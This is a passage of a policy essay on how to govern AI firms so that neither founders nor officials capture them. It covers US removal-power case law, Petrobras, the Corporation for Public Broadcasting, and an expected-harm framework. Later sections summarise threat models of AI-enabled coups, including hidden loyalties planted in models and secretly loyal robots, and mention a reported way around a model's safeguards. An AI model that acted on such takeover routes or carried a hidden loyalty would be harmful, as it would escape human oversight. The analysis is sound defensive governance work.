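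Emergency powers also let officials act when a company will not. If a model got out of control and attacked hospitals, a state-nominated director could do little beyond calling for a vote. Australia's infrastructure law lets the signals agency intervene directly in a serious cyber incident if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The minister responsible, the prime minister and the defence minister must all agree. If the law covered an AI firm's systems, officials could stop a founder without a seat on the firm's board.

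A written order may also be safer than an informal request. No judge reviewed the commerce secretary's request when he phoned U.S. Steel about Granite City, whereas a Judicial Commissioner has to approve a British capability notice. Abolishing formal powers could lead officials to rely more on informal requests.

The main American limit on emergency commands comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act then let the government requisition property, but the government considered this too slow, and Truman relied on his general powers as president instead. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him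 the power to seize the mills.

Under an opinion by Justice Robert Jackson that courts still use, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against what Congress wants, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. A president who seized an AI firm's data centres without relying on a statute would therefore have a weak legal case. If he used the Defense Production Act, the dispute would be about whether Congress had authorised that particular order.

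*Youngstown* also depended on the companies' freedom to object. Truman announced the seizure to the nation, and the steel companies' lawyers went to a judge the same night. A company under a secret order can often go to court too, but its customers and shareholders may not know there is a challenge to support.

### How the safeguards have performed

Judges who approve orders in advance rarely refuse. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance, reported just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers in 2023. Its Judicial Commissioners refused few applications, which IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes as usual. They also approved every notice to companies described in IPCO's report for 2018. A low refusal rate could mean that officials ask only for what the law allows, or that the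 judges are too lenient. The Apple case is more informative than the refusal rate. If the assumed facts are right, a Judicial Commissioner approved an order that reached iCloud users worldwide. The government did not limit it to British users until the order had leaked and American politicians had objected.

Later review has worked better in some cases. The tribunal exposed the unlawful use of section 94 and forced the government to acknowledge the Apple notice. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2007 that the FBI had missed possible violations involving national security letters in more than a fifth of the case files he sampled. Agents had also obtained phone records with hundreds of informal "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency that often did not exist.

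But reviewers depend on what agencies tell them. According to IPCO, Britain's prime minister told the commissioner in 2025 to investigate how the High Court and the tribunal had received false evidence about an MI5 informant known as Agent X. Seeking a review may also be expensive for companies. When Yahoo challenged an American surveillance directive in 2007, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, and the public did not learn until 2013 that it had brought the case.

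Outsiders can learn very little about any one company from published totals. American firms may report national security letters only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a reader cannot tell whether a firm received none or several hundred. In Britain, the prime minister decides whether to publish the annual oversight report in full after consulting the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), according to IPCO's *Annual Report 2021*. Even an accurate total would not show whether any of the orders targeted a political opponent.

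Powers with expiry dates have usually been renewed. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years. The most consequential renewal was the first, in 1953, a year after *Youngstown*, when Congress dropped the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict credit. Its members could judge those powers because businesses and voters had lived with them openly. Even if section 94 had come up for renewal, Parliament could not have judged it in the same way, because hardly any MPs knew what ministers were using it for.

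## Appointment, tenure and removal rules that might keep appointees independent

An appointee can more easily refuse an improper order if the official behind it cannot dismiss her. Rules on appointment, tenure, pay and removal, together called insulation, are meant to give her that security, but they also make it harder for voters to replace her.

### Who chooses the members

Suppose a seven-member panel can inspect an AI firm's models and block their release. If the president nominates all seven members, rules on tenure and removal can only delay his control of the panel. Splitting the nominations among several bodies helps if he has no leverage over them, but the Kremlin had leverage over the universities that nominated members of Yandex's foundation. Members may also defend the bodies that nominated them, which would make the panel slower to act against the firm's founder.

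A second body that must confirm nominees can reject the president's friends. But the US Senate can also leave seats empty for months, and senators have little reason to reject a nominee when their own party holds the presidency. Temasek's directors need the consent of Singapore's president, but this safeguard has a similar weakness because the president has usually come from the governing party.

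Some qualification rules keep out unskilled loyalists, and others stop one party from taking every seat. For an AI panel, requiring technical experience would favour people who have worked at the big firms and may want to go back. Limits on party membership can also fail, because nothing forces a president to fill the remaining seats. No more than three of the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may belong to one party, but when Trump dismissed the last two Democrats in March 2025, only Republicans were left.

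A cooling-off period makes people wait between a political or company job and the panel, or between the panel and their next job. This weakens their ties to an employer, but an engineer may not want to give up three years of pay at an AI company to serve.

### Terms, reappointment and pay

Under staggered terms, members leave in different years, so a new president can't replace them all at once. If directors can't be reappointed, a minister can't use the prospect of another term to influence them. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve a single eight-year term. The bank loses experienced people this way, and a member near the end of her term may still hope that a politician will find her another job.

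An official who can cut a panel member's salary may be able to pressure her without dismissing her. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce federal judges' pay while they serve, and a law could protect panel members' pay in the same way. The panel's budget needs protection too. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets its own budget without asking Congress. An AI panel could be funded by a levy on the whole industry, which would be safer than funding from the one firm it inspects, though voters would have less control over its spending.

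### How long it takes to win a majority

Suppose the seven members serve seven-year terms, and one term ends every 1 July. A president takes office on 20 January, and all seven members oppose him. He needs four appointees for a majority. If the Senate confirms each one immediately, he appoints the first after about five months and the fourth after about three years and five months.

If the president serves one four-year term, his appointees hold a majority on the panel for less than seven months of it. They then keep that majority for almost three and a half years of his successor's term, because he did not appoint the next three members to leave. Staggered terms therefore protect the panel from a new president partly by prolonging his predecessor's influence.

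The result changes a great deal with the rules on dismissal and vacancies.

| Rules and starting position | When the president's side has four seats |
|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause, immediate confirmation | 3 years 5 months |
| The same, but two members with several years left already support him | 1 year 5 months |
| Dismissal only for cause, each confirmation takes eight months | Not within a four-year term |
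| Dismissal only for cause, acting members fill expired seats | 3 years 5 months, without the Senate's consent |
| Dismissal at will, each confirmation takes eight months | 8 months |
| Dismissal at will, acting members fill the seats | The first day |

In the third row, the Senate would not confirm the fourth appointee until 1 March, after the president had left office. Acting members let him avoid that delay. In the fifth row, he nominates four people on his first day and dismisses the old members as the Senate confirms the new ones. He could also dismiss four members immediately. If the panel needs four members to act, it would then stop working, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's board did.

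A law could let a member stay after her term ends until the Senate confirms a successor. This would keep the panel working and leave the president no vacancy to fill with an acting member. However, senators who like her could keep her in office for years by not voting on a replacement.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, Congress could protect members of many federal commissions with for-cause removal, which lets a president dismiss them only for stated faults. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any of the faults in the statute, which were inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The Court ruled for Humphrey's estate, which was suing for his pay, because it considered the commission's work mostly judicial and legislative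 rather than executive.

*Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the commissioners had the same protection from the president. The Supreme Court struck down this double protection because a president could neither dismiss a bad board member nor punish the commissioners for keeping him. Congress had set up the board as a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides agreed that it was part of the government. A law that let protected commissioners appoint protected AI auditors would have had the same problem.

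The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) went much further and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the FTC, saying that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The court ruled six to three that he could dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. The majority reasoned that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so he must be able to dismiss the people who use them for him.

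Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters can hold a president responsible for his officials only if he can remove them. He added that officials who are free from the president often end up serving members of Congress instead. That is a fair reason to doubt that insulating officials makes them neutral experts. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that no clause in the Constitution deals specifically with removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

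An AI safety commission that wrote rules, licensed models and fined companies would closely resemble the FTC, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The same is likely true of the commissioners in Sanders's bill, because they would enforce an act of Congress against private companies. If they lost their protection from removal, a president could threaten to dismiss them unless they replaced a director who had refused him a favour.

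### What the ruling leaves of for-cause protection

The court did not say that everyone Congress gives a job to has executive power. It mentioned earlier cases on powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress make laws. A panel that inspected AI models and reported to Congress would therefore be more likely to keep its protection from removal than one that could block models, but a founder would also find it easier to ignore.

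Congress could still make it harder for a president to use a panel he had filled with allies. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or more than a simple majority of votes. In the example, a five-vote rule would delay the president's control by another year, to four years and five months. But it would also let three members who sided with a founder stop the panel from blocking his model. As a compromise, Congress could require five votes to demand a firm's confidential data and only four to delay a release.

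The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without protecting their members from the president. When Congress sets up an AI panel, it could include a clause that ends the panel's veto if its members lose that protection. A president would then gain much less from dismissing them, although the firm would lose an outside check. Without such a clause, Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take the power back, since Gorsuch expected a president to veto any bill that reduced it.

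### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, five of the nine justices held that this protection is constitutional. They relied on the example of the country's early national banks, which Congress had also kept out of the president's control.

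The case began in August 2025, when Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who chairs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, published a letter accusing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence. Cook denies fraud. Trump called for her resignation on social media less than half an hour after Pulte published the letter, and dismissed her five days later.

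The court let Cook stay while her lawsuit continues. It held that judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that those reasons must meet a substantial threshold. The president must also tell the governor what the evidence is and let her respond before he decides. The court did not rule on whether the accusation against Cook is true, or whether it would justify dismissal if it were. It noted in a footnote that Trump may try again to remove her.

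President Trump is trying again to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. On 7 October 2026 he created a committee to investigate her and ordered a closed four-hour hearing at the White House (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). The hearing has since been moved to 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). All three committee members are officials in his administration. Cook's lawyer says that one of them, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett, has prejudged the case, and that the White House has not said what standard of cause it will apply (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Cook has refused to attend, and the committee has reserved the right to hold that against her (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to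 participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

For-cause removal gives a president a reason to search an appointee's past for a fault he can cite as cause, and a hearing before his own staff may do little to stop him. Even so, Cook has kept her job for more than a year. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in her favor, so she could not work while it considered the case. The other dismissed commissioner resigned during the lawsuit, which ended his claim. An AI panel may have only weeks to decide whether to block a model, so a rule that keeps a member in her seat until a court rules on her removal could matter more than the exact definition of cause.

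Letting the firm or the other members sue over a dismissal would also help, because the dismissed member may need a new job and not pursue the case. But a founder could abuse that right to protect an ally who deserved to be dismissed.

The Federal Reserve's exception probably won't cover an AI panel, because it depends on the history of central banking. Congress could not safely avoid this problem by making the Federal Reserve supervise AI, since the majority expressly declined to approve new powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

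### When a company counts as part of the government

These rulings may not apply to a company director who exercises only the company's private rights. But Congress can't always turn an official into a private director by calling the body she serves a company. The artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, after it rejected his political display for a billboard in a New York station. Amtrak argued that it was not part of the government, citing the act that created it.

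In 1995, the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (Amtrak). It held that a company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In 2015, the Court applied similar reasoning to the separation of powers, holding that the government's practical control of Amtrak outweighed the label Congress had given it.

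OpenAI and Anthropic would remain private under this test, because they were not created by special laws and one government director would not give officials a majority on either board. Comsat was set up under a special law, but the president appointed only three of its 15 directors, so it would probably have remained private too. A new national AI company with a board mostly chosen by the president would count as government, so it could not refuse to serve people because of their political opinions.

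Not every part of the government exercises executive power, however. Whether a president could dismiss the directors of such a company at will might depend on what Congress let them do. Congress would have a better argument for protecting them from removal if they only ran a business than if they also licensed competitors' models.

### Directors chosen by states, courts or private bodies

The Second Bank of the United States, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors. The president appointed five and could remove them, while private stockholders chose the other 20. President Andrew Jackson hated the bank but could not take over its board by replacing five directors. However, the bank's charter had an end date, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend it. Expiry dates are dangerous for a body meant to restrain officials, although they are useful for limiting officials' secret powers.

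If a state governor chose a director for an AI firm, the president would normally have no right to dismiss her. But the governor might have that right, and state officials can want political favours too. Several states governed by different parties could share the board seats, so that no single governor controlled them all.

Courts are a less certain choice. The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint "inferior officers", who work under more senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Slaughter ruling leaves open whether a president could remove such officers directly. Judges might also dislike choosing people for a company's board and later hearing cases about what those people did.

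Directors chosen by universities, professional associations or a trust would be the hardest for the president to influence. He could still pressure the body that nominates them, for instance through its federal grants. If a federal law required the directors' approval before a firm could release a model, a court might also decide that they were exercising executive power, even though nobody in the government had appointed them.

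### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting changes its bylaws

A board that the president appoints can sometimes protect itself under ordinary company law. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a nonprofit that distributed federal money to public radio and television. The president chose its directors with the Senate's consent. In April 2025 a White House official emailed three of the five directors to say they were dismissed, and the corporation sued.

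Under District of Columbia law, whoever appoints a nonprofit's director can also remove that director unless the nonprofit's articles or bylaws say otherwise. The bylaws of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) had no rule on removal until May, when the corporation added one requiring the consent of two-thirds of the other directors. Randolph Moss, the judge in the CPB board removal case, had suggested such a change at a hearing (Current's *Judge denies CPB’s motion for emergency relief in board removal case*).

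Moss refused the corporation an emergency order but said the three directors could keep their seats, Stempel reported for Reuters. Moss also wrote that the president could not remove directors and then appoint replacements without the Senate's consent. The government sued the three directors in response. One of them, Laura Ross, gave up her seat in July 2025, while the case against the other two continued, according to Petrillo and Abufarha (2025), in *United States v. Ross*.

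That same month Congress cancelled the corporation's funding at Trump's request, and in August the corporation announced that it would close. The new bylaw had helped its directors against the president, but it could not help them once Congress acted with him.

### Brazil's 36-month rule and the oil company Petrobras

Brazil has tried harder than most countries to keep politicians out of state companies. It passed its State-Owned Enterprises Law in 2016, after investigators uncovered a bribery scheme at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. The law requires directors and executives to have relevant experience. It bars serving ministers and party leaders, as well as anyone who helped run a political party or organise an election campaign in the previous 36 months.

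Brazilian politicians tried to shorten the 36-month waiting period for campaign workers when it threatened to block an appointment. In December 2022 the president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, chose Aloizio Mercadante, who had worked on his campaign, to run the national development bank. Within hours the lower house of Congress voted to cut the waiting period to 30 days, but the bill then stalled in the Senate.

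Congress had not loosened the restrictions, but in March 2023 Ricardo Lewandowski, a judge on the Supreme Federal Court, suspended important parts of them in a case brought by a party allied with Lula. In May 2024 the full court upheld the law, but it let people appointed in the meantime keep their posts. The government therefore had almost 14 months to make appointments that the law was meant to forbid.

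The law also did little to protect appointees once they were in office. Directors of state companies serve terms of no more than two years, which all end at the same time, and the state can use its votes to replace them sooner. President Jair Bolsonaro forced out three Petrobras chief executives between February 2021 and June 2022, while voters were complaining about fuel prices. He announced the replacement of the third, José Mauro Coelho, about 40 days into Coelho's time in the job.

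In August 2022 Bolsonaro's government also bypassed the law's conflict-of-interest rules. Petrobras's board had found two of the government's candidates for director ineligible, partly because they held senior government jobs. The government used its majority of the votes at the shareholders' meeting to elect them anyway.

These dismissals did not quickly lower fuel prices. Joaquim Silva e Luna, the second chief executive under Bolsonaro, raised prices sharply in March 2022 and lost his job soon afterwards. His successor, Coelho, raised them again. Managers may have been more willing to resist because private shareholders could have sued them for selling fuel at a loss to help the president. Fuel prices fell before the election that October, under a fourth chief executive, but world oil prices were falling too.

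Lula used the same power. His first chief executive, Jean Paul Prates, loosened the link between fuel prices and import costs in 2023, as Lula had promised voters. Lula dismissed him a year later, mainly after disputes over dividends and investment rather than fuel prices. The 36-month rule had restricted whom the two presidents could appoint, but it did not limit how often they could replace the chief executive.

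The state controls most of Petrobras's votes, so it has far more power there than a single government-appointed director would give it at an AI firm. But if a president could replace the members of an AI panel every few weeks, the panel would be about as exposed to government control as Petrobras is, however well qualified its members were.

### A design and what it could withstand

A panel would be safer if its rules were in the firm's charter as well as in any statute. Its seven members would serve single seven-year terms, with one ending each year. Several states and private bodies would nominate them, and none could nominate for more than two seats. A member would stay until her successor took office, and nobody could appoint acting members.

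Five of the other six members could vote to remove her for listed faults, after a hearing, but she would keep her seat until a court reviewed the decision. She, the panel and any shareholder could sue. The founder could not change the charter's rules without the panel's consent. The panel could inspect models and delay their release, but it could not read users' chats or order the firm to build anything.

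| Part of the design | A hostile president alone | A president with Congress | Both, with compliant courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection in a federal statute | Fails if the panel has executive power | Fails, because Congress can repeal it | Fails |
| Staying in office during a lawsuit | Holds if judges act quickly | Uncertain | Fails |
| Tenure rules in the charter and several outside nominators | Should hold | Uncertain, because Congress could override the charter | Fails |
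| No access to chats and no power to command | Holds | Holds until Congress gives the panel more power | Limits what officials gain from the panel itself |

A president acting alone could still threaten the firm's contracts. But the firm's managers could not make the panel agree to what he wanted, so the threat would be less useful to him than the power to dismiss the panel's members.

A president with Congress on his side could change the law, and then only the courts could protect the firm's charter. They have protected a charter from a legislature before. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College, a private college, by rewriting its charter and adding trustees. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract the state could not break. But the constitutional clause it relied on binds the states, not Congress, so an AI firm would need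 a different argument, perhaps that Congress had taken its property without compensation.

If the courts also did what the president wanted, tenure rules would not protect the panel. Officials who controlled the panel could delay a rival's model or let a friendly founder release a dangerous one. They still could not use it to get chat records or a private copy of a model. They would have to demand those from the firm, where an engineer might refuse or tell a journalist.

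## Weighing capture by officials against capture by insiders

Even a panel with those protections would give officials some power over an AI firm that they lack today. Whether to accept that depends on how much the panel would restrain a founder. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for officials to do so.

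The trade-off can be written as a sum. Suppose a check lowers the chance of capture by insiders by *a* and raises the chance of capture by officials by *b*. Capture by insiders would do harm *L1*, and capture by officials would do harm *L2*. The check is worth having if

*a × L1 > b × L2*

Here *b* is only the chance of capture that the check adds. If a president could already get everything he wanted from a firm by threatening its contracts, *b* would be close to zero, however badly he behaved. Likewise, *a* excludes cases where the staff or the police would have stopped a founder anyway.

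### Strong courts and weak courts

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two countries each give a state body a veto over how an AI firm uses its unreleased models. In both, the veto lowers the founder's chance of capturing the firm within ten years by 2 percentage points. In one country, judges quickly review any use of the veto, and a court or an election would probably end a capture by officials before long. In the other, judges do what the president wants.

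| | Strong courts | Weak courts |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, fall in the chance of capture by insiders | 2 points | 2 points |
| *b*, rise in the chance of capture by officials | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| *L1*, harm from capture by insiders | 100 | 100 |
| *L2*, harm from capture by officials | 50 | 100 |
| *a × L1*, expected harm avoided | 2 | 2 |
| *b × L2*, expected harm added | 0.25 | 5 |
| Is the veto worth having? | Yes | No |

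Most of the difference comes from *b*. If *b* rises to 5 points in the country with strong courts and nothing else changes, the veto adds 2.5 units of harm and is no longer worth having. If *L2* doubles to 100 instead, the veto adds only 0.5 units and is still clearly worth having. *L2* alone would have to exceed 400, four times the harm a founder could do, before the veto stopped being worthwhile.

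Weaker courts don't always make a veto more dangerous, however. Once the Kremlin could take over companies by decree, the veto held by Yandex's foundation hardly mattered. A veto is probably most dangerous where a president can't openly seize a firm but could misuse the veto without a judge stopping him.

### How much a check would restrain a founder

A founder's main advantages are secrecy, technical control and speed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers models that companies use internally, warns that a company could gather dangerous power without its own governance bodies noticing. Even without a plot, a company's leaders could gain political power if a government came to rely on the company's AI for its most important operations. A director nominated by that government would have little to object to, because the government itself would have signed the contracts.

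A board may also be too slow. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and his co-authors imagine AI systems that do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Between monthly board meetings, such a system could do at least two and a half years of thinking.

Founders already control who can use some AI models, a power that governments would like to have. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could fix their defences. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* calls this a useful precedent but points out that it lets a few private individuals decide who can prepare for an attack.

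Even an imperfect check could prevent some captures. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. If that is right, a rule that no one can use an unrestricted model alone might stop most founders, though a determined one could get around it. But this is a guess about people's characters. The public record contains no case of a state-nominated director trying to stop an AI firm's founder from seizing power, successfully or not, so *a* has the least evidence behind it.

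### How much it would help officials

The evidence about *b* is better, because officials have already put pressure on firms where they held no seat, including Anthropic. The voluntary reviews introduced in June 2026 let firms give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect this access.

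A government could go further without buying any shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that officials might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model.

These powers are hard to use quietly, though, whereas an official with a veto in the firm's charter can bargain merely by holding it, as in the earlier example of the data-centre deal. So *b* is probably small for a director who can only read papers and cast one vote, and much larger for a minister whose approval is required for every model. It may also rise before elections, as lending by German savings banks did.

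### How bad each kind of capture would be

Officials command soldiers, police and prosecutors. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the checks on these powers are already weak, and that AI could remove an important one, people's ability to refuse orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. AI companies might not notice abuses of these powers, because government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models.

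A founder starts without an army. He would have to build one in secret, hack into the state's, or sell the state robots secretly loyal to him. But if he succeeded, voters would have no regular chance to remove him.

Elections limit the harm from officials only if the officials can lose. Suppose capture by officials does the same harm every year until the governing party loses an election, and elections come every four years. If the party has an even chance of losing each time, the capture lasts eight years on average. If AI helps it cut that chance to one in ten, the average rises to 40 years, and *L2* becomes five times as large.

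In the country with strong courts, *L2* would then be 250 instead of 50. The veto would still be worth having, because it would add 1.25 units of harm and avoid 2. But it would do more harm than good if *b* were above 0.8 points, compared with 4 points before. Strong courts therefore offer much less reassurance if a government can use AI to stay in power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how that might happen. A president puts all frontier AI under one agency, keeps the best models for himself, and uses them to plan his party's campaigns. The party wins by landslides. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and takes emergency powers. How plausible this is depends largely on how persuasive AI becomes, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may never be much more persuasive than people.

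Money could also weaken elections. Governments that live off oil revenue instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects AI revenue to have a similar effect. This would be a risk for the fund proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, which his office expects to be worth $7 trillion. He plans to pay out 5 per cent of it a year, more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Paying citizens directly should make the government less dependent on the money, but voters might then be reluctant to restrain the companies that paid them.

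According to *New 80k problem profile*, some people who worry about AI and power mainly fear the head of an AI company, and others a head of state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme possibility, which it calls speculative, that the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities decides what happens to the rest of the world. If this is right, *L1* and *L2* would both be enormous and probably similar in size, so the question would mainly be whether *a* is larger than *b*.

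### When the founder and the president are allies

The state's representative might work with the founder instead of trying to stop them, as the comparison has so far assumed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes a hypothetical case in which the three largest AI companies sell their data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Both sides get what they want, so neither has to capture the other.

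A state board seat meant to restrain a founder could protect him if he and the president wanted favors from each other. The founder might want an antitrust case dropped, and the president might want the chat records of his critics. The seat would give them a respectable reason to keep in touch, and the state's director could help the founder outvote any directors who objected to the exchange.

To include this, let *c* be the amount by which a check raises the chance of joint capture, and *L3* the harm that joint capture would do. The check is then worth having if

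*a × L1 > b × L2 + c × L3*

*L3* is probably the largest of the three harms, because a president who would otherwise prosecute the founder protects him instead. If *L3* is 200 in the country with strong courts, the veto fails once *c* exceeds about 0.9 percentage points. A founder and a president can make a deal without a board seat, so *c* includes only the deals that the seat makes possible.

80,000 Hours tells a fictional story in which officials lose control of a company they oversee. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he drops the proposal. Oversight fails because the officials, though not corrupt, rely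 on Apex's AI to judge Apex. A real panel could reduce this risk by buying its AI from a different company.

Regulators have become too close to companies in other industries. R Street Institute describes how President Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board was so used to protecting the airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers. Shared profits can have a similar effect. Schneier on Security argues that Norway's government has done less about climate change because it depends on the oil companies its wealth fund invests in.

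There is little sign of such an alliance behind OpenAI's offer of a stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman discussed public ownership with both Sanders and the administration, and met other members of Congress. That looks more like ordinary lobbying than a secret deal with one president.

### Which instruments help against both dangers

The table lists instruments roughly from best to worst. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested most of them on AI firms.

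| Instrument | Effect on a founder | Effect on officials | If they work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing firms | Rivals may expose or resist him | They have to put pressure on several firms | Rivals left out of the deal may object |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report him | Staff can report them too | Helps if staff can go to opposition politicians |
| Outside audits, with results sent to several bodies | Auditors may find a hidden loyalty | They learn about the model but can't block it | Helps if neither of them chose the auditor |
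| Two-key rule for unrestricted models | He can't use one alone | They can't either | Fails if they hold both keys |
| Veto held by a panel with several appointers | The panel can delay him | One president would struggle to control it | Helps if enough members are independent of both |
| One director chosen by a minister | May learn of his plans | They gain information and one vote | The founder gains an ally on the board |
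| Veto held by a minister | Can stop him if the minister knows | They gain a strong bargaining tool | The minister can simply choose not to use it |
| Power to command the firm | Can stop him quickly | They can order the abuse themselves | An order gives the founder legal cover |

Many safeguards against one danger make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting the best models to governments and trusted partners may prevent some disasters, but the risk of concentrated power is a reason to distribute AI more widely and make its use more transparent. Rights to know are better here than rights to command, because they can restrain a founder without letting officials give orders.

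For example, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as its training ends and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. Anyone could later compare fingerprints to see whether someone had changed the model. An official who held a copy of the fingerprint would learn nothing about the firm's users. But a fingerprint would not reveal a hidden loyalty planted during training, so auditors would also need the training data and code.

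A founder allied with the president has little to fear from an audit that only the president's staff see. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes also sharing sensitive findings with legislators from all major parties. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, which could demand documents instead of waiting for a company to offer them.

Officials' own use of AI needs the same scrutiny. Forethought wants agencies to log how they use AI and keep the logs as federal records. It also proposes giving Congress's auditors more capacity to inspect secret uses and letting national security staff take their concerns to Congress. These measures would make capture by officials less likely without weakening any check on founders.

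How well a two-key rule works depends on who holds the keys. Suppose two people must approve any use of a model without safeguards, and each would agree to an improper request one time in ten. If they decide independently, both would agree only one time in a hundred. If the founder chose two loyal friends, both might agree almost one time in ten, so the second key would add very little protection. A third key, held by someone the opposition chose, would make a deal between the founder and the president harder, but it could also delay an urgent response to an attack.

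Whistleblower protection needs fewer formal powers, but it works only while people do enough of the work to notice abuses. If AI replaces most of a firm's engineers or a ministry's analysts, few people will be left to report them. That is a reason to rank competition higher, because rival firms would still have the skill and the motive to look for faults in each other's models.

Having more firms also means having more founders who might try to seize power, and rivals may neglect safety to get ahead. Still, a founder would find it harder to overpower a country where other firms had models as good as his. A president could pressure all the firms at once, but with more firms, it is more likely that one would refuse, as Anthropic did.

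Cloud companies could be another outside check. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A founder who rents computing power would struggle to hide a large training run from his supplier. But only a few companies can provide that much computing power, so officials might pressure them too.

### Whether nationalisation would be safer

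Nationalisation would end the founder's ownership of the firm, so it seems the surest way to prevent capture by insiders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose it for the two companies if they fail financially. They would run the companies' research like national laboratories, with oversight by Congress, and the data centres like public utilities. The models could then serve the public instead of shareholders.

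In June the same writers had criticised the senator's plan to take half of each company, because a government that profits from AI firms has a reason to protect them. Public laboratories without a profit target would avoid that problem. But the writers' plan for nationalisation begins only once the companies have failed. A founder whose firm was about to dominate the world would probably have no trouble finding investors, so the plan would be unlikely to apply to that firm.

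Others favour a single project for security reasons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep hostile states from stealing AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between allied governments and private firms, which could eventually take over most frontier training. The paper expects the partnership to improve security and public legitimacy, but concedes that it might reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to one.

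The R Street Institute fears political control of what models say. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who warned that nationalisation would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward". A supporter of nationalisation could reply that a few executives already decide what models say, and that citizens can at least vote against a government. R Street answers that users who distrust one company's model can switch to another, but could not if the government had the only good one.

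After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might be able to dismiss the head of a national laboratory at will. That would weaken another argument supporters could make, that Congress would design the laboratory to resist a bad president. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a government could drop a single project's safeguards more easily than competing firms could stop competing. An allied partnership might do better, because foreign governments could object, but the Americans would lead it and probably control most of the computing power.

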